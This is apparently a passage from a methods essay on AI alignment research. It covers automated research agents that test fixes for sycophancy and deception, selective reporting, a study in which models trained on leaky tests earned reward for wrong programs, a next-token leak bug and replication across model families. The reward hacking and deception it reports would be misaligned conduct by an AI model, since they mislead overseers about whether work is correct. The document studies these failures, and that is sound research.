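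In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 that cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. The agents proposed ways to reduce failures such as sycophancy and deception, and tested each one with about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. An hour of an agent's work may not be worth an hour of a researcher's, and the $4 covers only running the agent's model. The task also suited agents because they could quickly check which methods worked using benchmark scores. No such score measures whether an experiment separates two explanations, so people will probably have to judge that for now.

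Cheap labour also makes it easier to try many methods or analyses and report the best. Chen and colleagues note that their top result is biased upwards because it was selected from about 150 scored methods. Zhang measured a similar problem in an exploratory finding that models trained on the original tests improved less on held-out problems with leaky tests. There were 106 valid ways to define the comparison, and adjusting for that choice raised the p-value to between 0.09 and 0.39, depending on how the adjustment was made. To limit selective reporting, Chen and colleagues had each agent describe its method before seeing any results, and a second model checked that the code matched the description.

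Coding mistakes are especially dangerous in a crossed study because a fault that appears only under one combination of settings looks like an interaction. Sengupta found a fault of roughly this kind during development. One routine let the model see the next token when its data had a particular width, and tests at smaller widths had missed it. The resulting loss was implausibly low, but a subtler fault might have passed for a discovery. Before reporting an interaction, researchers should read samples from the cells that produce it and rerun at least one of those cells with independently written code.

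Scale is harder to deal with. Zhang repeated the whole study in two other model families of similar size. In all three families, between 45% and 63% of the reward for faulty answers went to programs that were genuinely wrong. The finding of smaller improvements on leaky held-out problems did not replicate cleanly. Chen and colleagues' best methods kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times as large, which is mildly encouraging, but they had selected those methods for generalizing well.

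After the small study, a group would probably learn more by testing another model than by running more seeds. It could take the largest interaction, fix the other three causes at levels where that interaction is visible, and repeat the four remaining cells on a larger model from a different family. Three seeds per cell would make 12 runs, which is too few to measure a small interaction but enough to see whether a large one keeps its sign.
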